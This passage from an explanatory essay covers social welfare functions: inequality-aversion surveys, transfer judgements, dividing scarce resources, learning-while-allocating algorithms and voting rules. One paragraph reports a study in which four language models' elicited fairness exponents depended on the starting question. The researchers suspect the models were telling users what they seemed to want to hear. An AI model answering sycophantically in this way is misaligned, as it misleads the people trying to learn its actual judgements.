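| *Inequality Aversion in Health*, Norway | Health | 3.52 | 76% | 13.9 years |
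| Robson and colleagues, Netherlands | Health | 5.36 | 85% | 9.4 years |
| Robson and colleagues, England | Health | 10.95 | 93% | 4.6 years |

For a Dutch group that starts at 68 years, the power mean and the Kolm function give nearly the same limit, 58.0 and 58.6 years. Under the Gini function fitted to the same answer, a gain of about 181 years for the best-off fifth would make up for the worst-off fifth losing all 68.

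One can also calculate η from the share that people want to protect, as 1 + ln 2/ln(1/share). Someone who would protect 75 per cent has an η of 3.4, and someone who would protect 90 per cent has an η of 7.6. Fleurbaey and Zambrano conjecture that asking people about this share leads to higher values than the leaky bucket, because people dislike losses and focus on the waste in the leaky bucket, but on the person who has to make the sacrifice in the new question. They have not tested this in a survey, but they recommend that future surveys include questions of this kind.

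Putting the question to people like Layard and Oparina's respondents would be especially useful. The respondents' median η of 0.48 allows one person to lose everything if another gains enough, and few of them probably noticed this when they chose. Some might raise their η if they learned of it, while others might decide that unlimited gains are too unrealistic to guide policy.

Power means protect the same share of what a person has, whatever their level. Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest protecting a larger share for people who have less. They set a floor c and apply the power-mean formula to ln(y/c) instead of y, with a parameter γ in place of η. With γ = 2, the protected level is the geometric mean of c and y. If c is 1, a person at 4 keeps at least 2, or half, while a person at 100 keeps at least 10, or a tenth. The rule is neither scale-invariant nor translation-invariant, and it can't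 be applied to anyone below the floor.

### Judgements about transfers

The surveys so far assume that people's judgements fit one of the families. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested this with 1,028 people who were representative of the French population in age, gender, employment and income. Respondents compared lists of five incomes, such as (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) and (3, 6, 10, 14, 17), and said which was less unequal. The second list always differed from the first by a transfer of one unit to a poorer person. Each respondent also had to compare four unequal lists with complete equality, and only 448 people got all four right. Their answers to the other questions were as follows:

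| One unit moves from | Less unequal | Equivalent or undecided | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 66.8% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| One of the middle three to poorest | 59.3% | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Richest to one of the middle three | 52.0% | 34.0% | 14.1% |
| One of the middle three to another | 39.4% | 42.2% | 18.5% |

Aymeric and Magdalou conclude that a majority rejects the Pigou-Dalton principle for transfers in the middle of the distribution. That conclusion is too strong, because most of those who did not accept such transfers called the two distributions equivalent or could not decide. Only 18.5 per cent of the answers contradict the weak version of the principle, under which a transfer never makes a distribution more unequal.

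The pattern resembles earlier results from students, who compared variations on (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). In five studies, between 54 and 80 per cent agreed that a transfer from the richest to the poorest reduces inequality, but only 33 to 58 per cent agreed about a transfer from the person at 9 to the person at 5. At most 26 per cent of the students in any study gave answers that all fit the principle.

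One explanation is that people object to a transfer that leaves the poorest behind or lets the richest keep everything. Another is that transfers in the middle cross fewer ranks and usually span smaller gaps, so their effect may have been harder to see. The second can't fully explain why respondents preferred transfers to the poorest over transfers from the richest, since the two types cross the same number of ranks on average.

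Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted a one-parameter Gini function and a sum of powers of income to each person's answers. The Gini function fitted better for about 70 per cent of people. Its median δ was 2.23 with one fitting algorithm and 2.04 with another, both close to the ordinary Gini value of 2. For the sum of powers, the median η was 0.31 or 0.74, depending on the algorithm.

These parameters don't show how much income people would sacrifice for equality, because both lists in every question had the same total. The estimates depend only on which transfers people considered equalizing, so a person with a δ of 2 in this experiment might still refuse a leak that the Gini function would allow.

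When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated a separate weight for each rank, the medians again looked similar to the Gini weights:

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gini | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Median, first algorithm | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Median, second algorithm | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The first set of medians violates the transfer principle, because the fourth person has more weight than the second or third. Only 10 or 36 per cent of individuals, depending on the algorithm, had weights that never rose with income. The "median individual" also combines the middle value at each point, so it may not match the views of any actual respondent. The result is therefore better evidence that the Gini index is a reasonable compromise than that people weigh incomes the way it does.

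Even as a compromise, it may not suit other countries. In a representative Swedish sample, the median person gave the poor more weight than the Gini index of income implies (*Parameterizing standard measures of income and health inequality using choice experiments*).

### Inferring a rule from decisions

A decision maker's past choices can replace survey answers. If an official who uses a power mean with equal weights prefers Y to X, the official's q must be below 0.33, the value at which the ranking of X and Y switches. If the official also prefers (3, 4, 9) to (3, 5, 5), q must be above about −2.6. Each further choice can narrow this range if the ranking of its two options switches at a value inside the range.

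When the weights are known, the number of choices Pardeshi and colleagues require for reliable predictions grows only logarithmically with the number of people n, because each comparison can switch direction only a limited number of times as q varies. With k comparisons, the possible values of q fall into at most about 2nk intervals, and all values in an interval give the same k answers. As k grows, the 2^k conceivable sets of answers soon outnumber the intervals, so a rule is unlikely to fit many choices by luck.

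If the decision maker also reports a welfare score for each option and the weights are known, the required number does not depend on n. If a fraction ρ of the choices is wrong at random, the required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of the choices are wrong and 25 when 40 per cent are.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm using utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people connected with a food charity. They generated scores and choices from a power mean with known weights and a known q, rather than using the charity's actual decisions, then added errors and tried to recover the rule. With scores, the algorithm closely recovered a q of 2.72, a value that favours inequality in utilities. With choices and a q of −1.62, predictions improved as the number of choices grew, but the estimates of q varied more. They suggest that changes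 in q affect the fit less when q is negative. If so, q is hardest to estimate for decision makers who are strongly averse to inequality.

This matters less for imitating a decision maker than for understanding one, since rules with quite different exponents may predict nearly the same choices. The method also assumes that the utilities are known and that the decision maker uses some power mean, so it will return a q even for an official who follows a Gini function or responds to political pressure.

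Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose which questions to ask instead of relying on past choices. They work with harms, for which exponents run from 1, the utilitarian case, to infinity, where only the worst-off group matters. After each answer, the procedure generates a new pair of outcomes to distinguish between the exponents that remain possible, much like a binary search.

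It measures progress by the largest possible difference between the scores of two rules, because equal steps in the exponent can change the score by different amounts. If one of two equally large groups suffers a harm of 1 and the other none, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.71 as the exponent goes from 1 to 2, but only from 0.93 to 0.99 as it goes from 10 to 100.

Becquey and colleagues applied the procedure to four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. It needed 10 questions or fewer on average to come within 0.0001 of a final rule. But in a disaster-relief scenario, all four models came out roughly utilitarian when the search started at an exponent of 1, and tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models keep answering in line with the position implied by the first questions, perhaps because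 models tend to tell users what those users seem to want to hear, and propose asking some random questions first to weaken this effect.

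## Dividing a scarce resource under each family

An official with a budget has to create a distribution as well as compare existing ones such as X = (1, 4, 10) and Y = (3, 4, 5). Suppose there is one unit of a resource, such as an hour of tutoring, to divide between two people who have zero utility without it. Let μ be the utility a person gains per unit of the resource, with μ = 1 for the first person and μ = 2 for the second. If the first person gets a share p, the utilities are p and 2(1 − p).

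If both people get something at the best division, moving a sliver of the resource from one to the other must leave welfare unchanged. Each person's rate times the value of a unit of utility to that person must therefore be equal. With equal individual weights, the power mean makes μᵢuᵢ^(q−1) the same for everyone. Substituting uᵢ = μᵢpᵢ and solving for the shares gives

pᵢ proportional to μᵢ^(q/(1−q)).

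The utilities are then proportional to μᵢ^(1/η). For the Kolm function, μᵢe^(−αuᵢ) must be the same for everyone, and taking logarithms gives

uᵢ − uⱼ = ln(μᵢ/μⱼ)/α.

In the example the gap is 0.693/α, so p = (2 − 0.693/α)/3. The value of p is 0.44 at α = 1 and reaches zero at α ≈ 0.35. At any lower α, the second person gets everything.

The Gini function has no such balancing point. As long as the first person is worse off, each unit of the resource moved to them adds λ₁ to social welfare and subtracts 2λ₂, however much they already have. If λ₁ is more than twice λ₂, transfers should continue until the two utilities are equal. If it is less than twice λ₂, no transfer is worthwhile. If it is exactly twice λ₂, every division from no transfer to equal utilities is equally good.

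| Rule | First person's share | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Power mean, q = 0.5 | 0.33 | (0.33, 1.33) |
| Power mean, q = 0 | 0.50 | (0.50, 1.00) |
| Power mean, q = −1 | 0.59 | (0.59, 0.83) |
| Kolm, α = 0.3 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Kolm, α = 1 | 0.44 | (0.44, 1.13) |
| Kolm, α = 2 | 0.55 | (0.55, 0.90) |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Gini, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67) |
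| Maximin | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67) |

### The person who benefits less

The rates 1 and 2 match Sen's example, in which a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any income, so the utilitarian rule gives the disabled person less income. Sen proposed a weak equity axiom to rule this out. Matsuyama quotes a version of it in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*: someone who would be worse off than another person whenever the two had equal incomes must not receive less income than that person.

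Among the power means, only those with q at or below 0 satisfy the axiom in the example. The median η of 0.48 that Layard and Oparina found for life satisfaction would give the first person 32 per cent of the resource. Kolm functions satisfy the axiom here when α is at least 1.39, and Gini functions do when λ₁ is more than twice λ₂. But a Gini function with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 gives the first person nothing if the second person's rate is above 3. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen later called his own axiom "unnecessarily demanding" as a basis for rejecting utilitarianism. To reject it, one need only hold that the first person's disadvantage counts for something, and any power mean with q below 1 reflects that.

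The geometric mean divides the resource equally whatever the rates are. Doubling one person's rate doubles the product of the utilities for every possible division, so the best division stays the same. The division is also equal under diminishing returns if each person's utility is a personal constant times the same power of income. In the earlier example with 10 units of income and square-root utilities, the geometric mean gives each person 5, whereas the utilitarian split was 2 and 8. But the equal division depends on people having zero utility without the resource. If both people in the present example start with 1 unit of utility, the geometric mean gives the first only a quarter of the resource, while the Kolm and Gini divisions don't change.

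The Kolm function is the only one under which each person's percentage share depends on the total amount to be divided. At α = 1, the first 0.35 units all go to the second person. After that, the first person gets twice as much of any additional resource as the second, so that their utilities rise equally. The first person therefore gets 44 per cent of one unit but 59 per cent of three. An official who divided three units one at a time, ignoring what people had already received, would give the first person 44 per cent of the total instead of the 59 per cent that maximises the function.

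With more people, a Gini function can give some of them equal utility and others nothing. Suppose three people convert the resource into utility at rates of 1, 2 and 4, and the function uses the ordinary weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Raising all three by one unit of utility uses 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 units of the resource and adds 1 to the score, or 0.57 per unit. Raising only the second and third people together adds 0.59 per unit, and raising the third alone adds 0.44. The best division therefore gives utilities of (0, 1.33, 1.33), and the person who benefits least from the resource gets none of it. The geometric mean gives each person a third of the resource, for utilities of (0.33, 0.67, 1.33).

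### Why the best division is easy to find

All three functions are monotone, meaning that the score never falls when someone gains, so there is no reason to leave any of the resource unused. They are also concave, meaning that a division halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores. If a better division exists, even a small step towards it is an improvement, so a computer can improve a division in small steps without getting stuck at one that is better only than similar divisions.

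The number of people who reach a threshold lacks this property. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) excludes such measures from its methods for this reason. With a threshold of 0.9 and rates of 1 and 2, one person is above the threshold when the utilities are (1, 0) or (0.4, 1.2), but nobody is above it at the division halfway between them, which gives (0.7, 0.6).

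For the power means and Kolm functions, a method called water-filling finds the best division directly. Suppose two units are available for three people with rates of 1, 2 and 4, and nobody can use more than one unit. At q = 0.5, shares proportional to the rates would give the third person 8/7 of a unit. We cap this at 1 and divide the remaining unit between the other two in the ratio 1 to 2, so the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A Kolm function needs one more step, because some people may get nothing when the resource is too scarce.

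The Gini function looks harder because it sorts the utilities, and their order depends on the division we are trying to find. Nguyen and Weng (2018), in *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use a solution due to Ogryczak and Sliwinski. Let Lₖ be the total utility of the k worst-off people. Then

W = (λ₁ − λ₂)L₁ + (λ₂ − λ₃)L₂ + … + λₙLₙ.

These are the running totals used earlier to compare X and Y, and we can calculate each without sorting. Lₖ is the highest value, over all cut-offs r, of k times r minus the sum of everyone's shortfalls below r. For the two worst-off people in X, a cut-off of 3 gives 6 − 2 = 4, a cut-off of 4 gives 8 − 3 = 5, and a cut-off of 12 gives 24 − 11 − 8 − 2 = 3. No cut-off gives more than 5, so L₂ = 5.

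Each shortfall must be at least zero and at least r minus the person's utility. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can choose the cut-offs and shortfalls together with the division. Because the weights never increase with rank, every Lₖ has a nonnegative coefficient in the score, so maximizing the score also raises each total to its correct value. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) applies Gini functions to recommender systems, with one function for the users and another for the items that compete for their attention.

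### When the resource comes in whole pieces

These guarantees assume that the resource can be divided finely. If each person must get a whole item or nothing, halfway divisions may not exist. Nguyen and Weng consider tasks such as assigning papers to reviewers, where maximizing the sum is easy but maximizing the minimum is already hard in general. Commercial software can take hours with a Gini objective, even on fairly small problems. Their faster approximate method came within 0.3 per cent of the best possible score in every case where they knew that score.

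Separable functions are sometimes easier to use with indivisible goods. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study how to select a fixed number of people for a benefit such as a job interview or a mortgage. Each person has a baseline utility b and would gain a if selected. A power mean adds up a function g of each person's utility, so the best choice is to select the people with the highest g(a + b) − g(b). This works because selecting one person doesn't change how much selecting another would add to the total. Under a Gini function, selecting one person can change how much selecting another would add, because it may change the other person's rank.

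Suppose the resource would raise one person from 1 to 2 and another from 4 to 7. The square-root rule selects the second person, while the geometric mean selects the first, because doubling is a larger proportional gain than 75 per cent. In simulations with a disadvantaged group, Chen and colleagues found that a higher η raised the share of that group that was selected. The share levelled off at two thirds in a scenario where being selected would harm a third of the group, as when people can't repay a mortgage and face eviction.

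If some utilities are zero or negative, Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility. This can change the choice, as with X and Y. After adding 10 units to each person's utility, maximizing the geometric mean selects the second person.

The Kolm function is also a sum inside a logarithm, which makes it easier to choose where to build supermarkets or clinics. If each resident uses one location, we can calculate the exponential for every possible distance in advance, and the objective becomes linear in the yes-or-no choices. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* uses this kind of linear model, after fixing the aversion parameter so that it doesn't depend on the locations chosen.

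### Learning the rates while allocating

Officials rarely know how much each person benefits. Pardeshi and colleagues study a fixed population of n people in which k identical, indivisible items arrive each round and each person can receive at most one. A recipient's utility varies randomly around an unknown average μᵢ, and everyone else gets zero. The official chooses each person's chance pᵢ of receiving an item, and the social welfare function takes the expected utilities μᵢpᵢ as inputs. Realized utilities would be zero in each round for everyone who missed out. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise applies a Gini function to expected returns.

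Once everyone has received at least one item, the algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate of each rate, which is the average so far plus a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate. It then finds the best chances for these estimates, uses them to draw k recipients, and updates those recipients' estimates.

Because welfare is monotonic in the rates, limits on the rates give limits on welfare. Suppose one item arrives per round and we are confident that one rate lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other between 1.6 and 2.4. The best achievable geometric mean is half the square root of the product of the rates, so it must lie between 0.57 and 0.85. Pardeshi and colleagues build these limits so that, with high probability, they hold in all rounds simultaneously. An official can therefore stop a trial as soon as the lower limit passes a target, without invalidating the result.

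Optimistic algorithms usually try uncertain options more often. Here they can do the reverse, because a power mean with q below 0 gives a smaller share to someone with a higher estimated rate. The guarantee still holds because the error in a person's expected utility is the error in the rate times the chance of receiving an item, so it is small when that chance is small.

The welfare lost to errors depends on how fast the function can change. As with the measurement errors discussed earlier, the score can be off by at most the largest error in the utilities times a fixed number: 1 for Kolm functions, the sum of the weights for Gini functions, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest utility for power means. Pardeshi and colleagues calculate this ratio from the utilities of people who receive the resource, but their proof should use expected utilities, which can be much lower. For example,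 if everyone who receives the resource gets a utility of exactly 1, the ratio is 1. But if two people have chances of 0.1 and 0.9 of receiving it, raising both expected utilities by 0.01 raises the geometric mean by 0.016, more than the 0.01 that this ratio allows. The proof for power means therefore has a gap, which guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance would close.

Regret is the total welfare lost over T rounds compared with using the best chances from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, Pardeshi and colleagues show that it grows no faster than

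L × (n + √(nkT)),

where L is the limit on how fast the function changes. Over a long period, the average loss per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. No algorithm can do much better in the utilitarian case, where √(nkT) is also a lower bound. Other cases can be much easier. The geometric mean requires no knowledge of the rates to find the best chances, so its regret is close to zero.

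The experiments used 50 simulated people with utilities between 0.1 and 1, and ran for up to 256,000 rounds. Regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in all three families. Among power means, regret fell as q rose towards 0, then increased between 0 and 1. It was usually highest when there were enough items for some but not most of the population. For maximin, it peaked at about 20 items per round and then dropped sharply. Once the person with the lowest rate receives an item every round, more items can't raise the minimum. For two people with rates of 1 and 2, this happens at 1.5 items per round.

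A division with low regret can still give the items to the wrong people. Under the Gini function with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, suppose the first person's rate is 1 and the second's is 2.9. The best division gives the first person 74 per cent. If we overestimate the second rate as 3.1, the first person gets nothing, but the score only falls from 0.74 to 0.73. Under power means and Kolm functions, the same error changes the division gradually.

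### Estimating welfare near the geometric mean

Choosing a division and measuring its welfare are different tasks, and the geometric mean makes the first easy and the second hard. Cousins shows that for q from 0 up to (but not including) 1, there is no limit on how steeply a power mean can rise when someone's utility is close to zero. Suppose one of two people has a utility of 1, and we don't know whether the other has 0 or 0.01:

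| Rule | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (0.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean, q = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.303 |
| Power mean, q = 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Power mean, q = −1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Kolm, α = 1 | 0.380 | 0.387 |
| Gini, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.258 |

The problem is worse for small groups. If the worse-off person has an individual weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.63. When q is below 0, the slope near zero is finite but can be very large. With a weight of one third and q = −0.1, it reaches about 59,000.

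Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many observations. By Cousins's bounds, halving the error of a power mean takes, in the worst case, 16 times as many at q = 0.5, and 64 times as many at q = 0 when the smallest group has a third of the weight. His simulation used a minority with a third of the weight and an average utility of 0.001, and a majority with an average of 0.999. The true geometric mean is 0.10, but with 100 observations per group, overestimating the minority's average by one standard error raises the estimated geometric mean to 0.31. The simulation's estimates varied most when q was near 0.

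These bounds describe the worst case. When utilities are nearly equal, a power mean behaves almost like an ordinary average. Cousins therefore recommends increasing the sample in stages and stopping when the estimate is precise enough, with a correction for the repeated checks. An analyst who expects some people's utilities to be close to zero should report the range of possible scores, or use a Kolm or Gini function, which is much less sensitive to such values.

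### When only rankings are known

Voting is a related problem in which one option has to be chosen for everyone and voters report only how they rank the options. *Optimal Voting*, from October 2026, examines which voting rule gives the highest expected power mean of voters' utilities from the chosen option. It assumes that all voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution and that no option is favoured in advance.

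For a large electorate, the best rule gives each option points for its position on each ballot and elects the option with the most points. The points for position k are the expected value of g(U₍ₖ₎), where U₍ₖ₎ is a voter's utility from their k-th choice. In the utilitarian case, this rule is exactly optimal for any number of voters. For the geometric mean, there is an exactly optimal version whose points depend on the number of voters.

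Suppose there are three options and each voter's utility for each option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A voter's first, second and third choices have expected utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the utilitarian rule gives them 1, 1/2 and 0 points. The expected logarithms of the utilities are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6, which rescale to 1, 2/3 and 0 points.

If 52 of 100 voters rank the options A, B, C and the other 48 rank them C, B, A, then A wins under the utilitarian points, with 52 to B's 50 and C's 48. Under the points for the geometric mean, B wins with about 67. As q falls further, a second choice becomes worth almost as much as a first, provided utilities have a positive lower bound. In the limit, the rule elects the option with the fewest last places.

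If the rule instead draws the winner at random, with chances proportional to points, the best rule for every q is to elect the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. Under the paper's assumptions, one voter's ranking gives no information about what the others want, so there is no reason to depart from that voter's first choice. In the simulations, however, randomized rules achieved much less of the possible gain than deterministic ones.

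The independence assumption is the main weakness, as the paper acknowledges, because real voters often share interests. With many independent voters, all options also come close to the same welfare, so the theorem is about choosing among nearly equally good options. The paper also simulated voters and options as locations in a space, with voters preferring nearby options. The best points for each position then often differed greatly from the formula, although in one version equal steps between positions did almost as well as the best points found, whatever the value of q.
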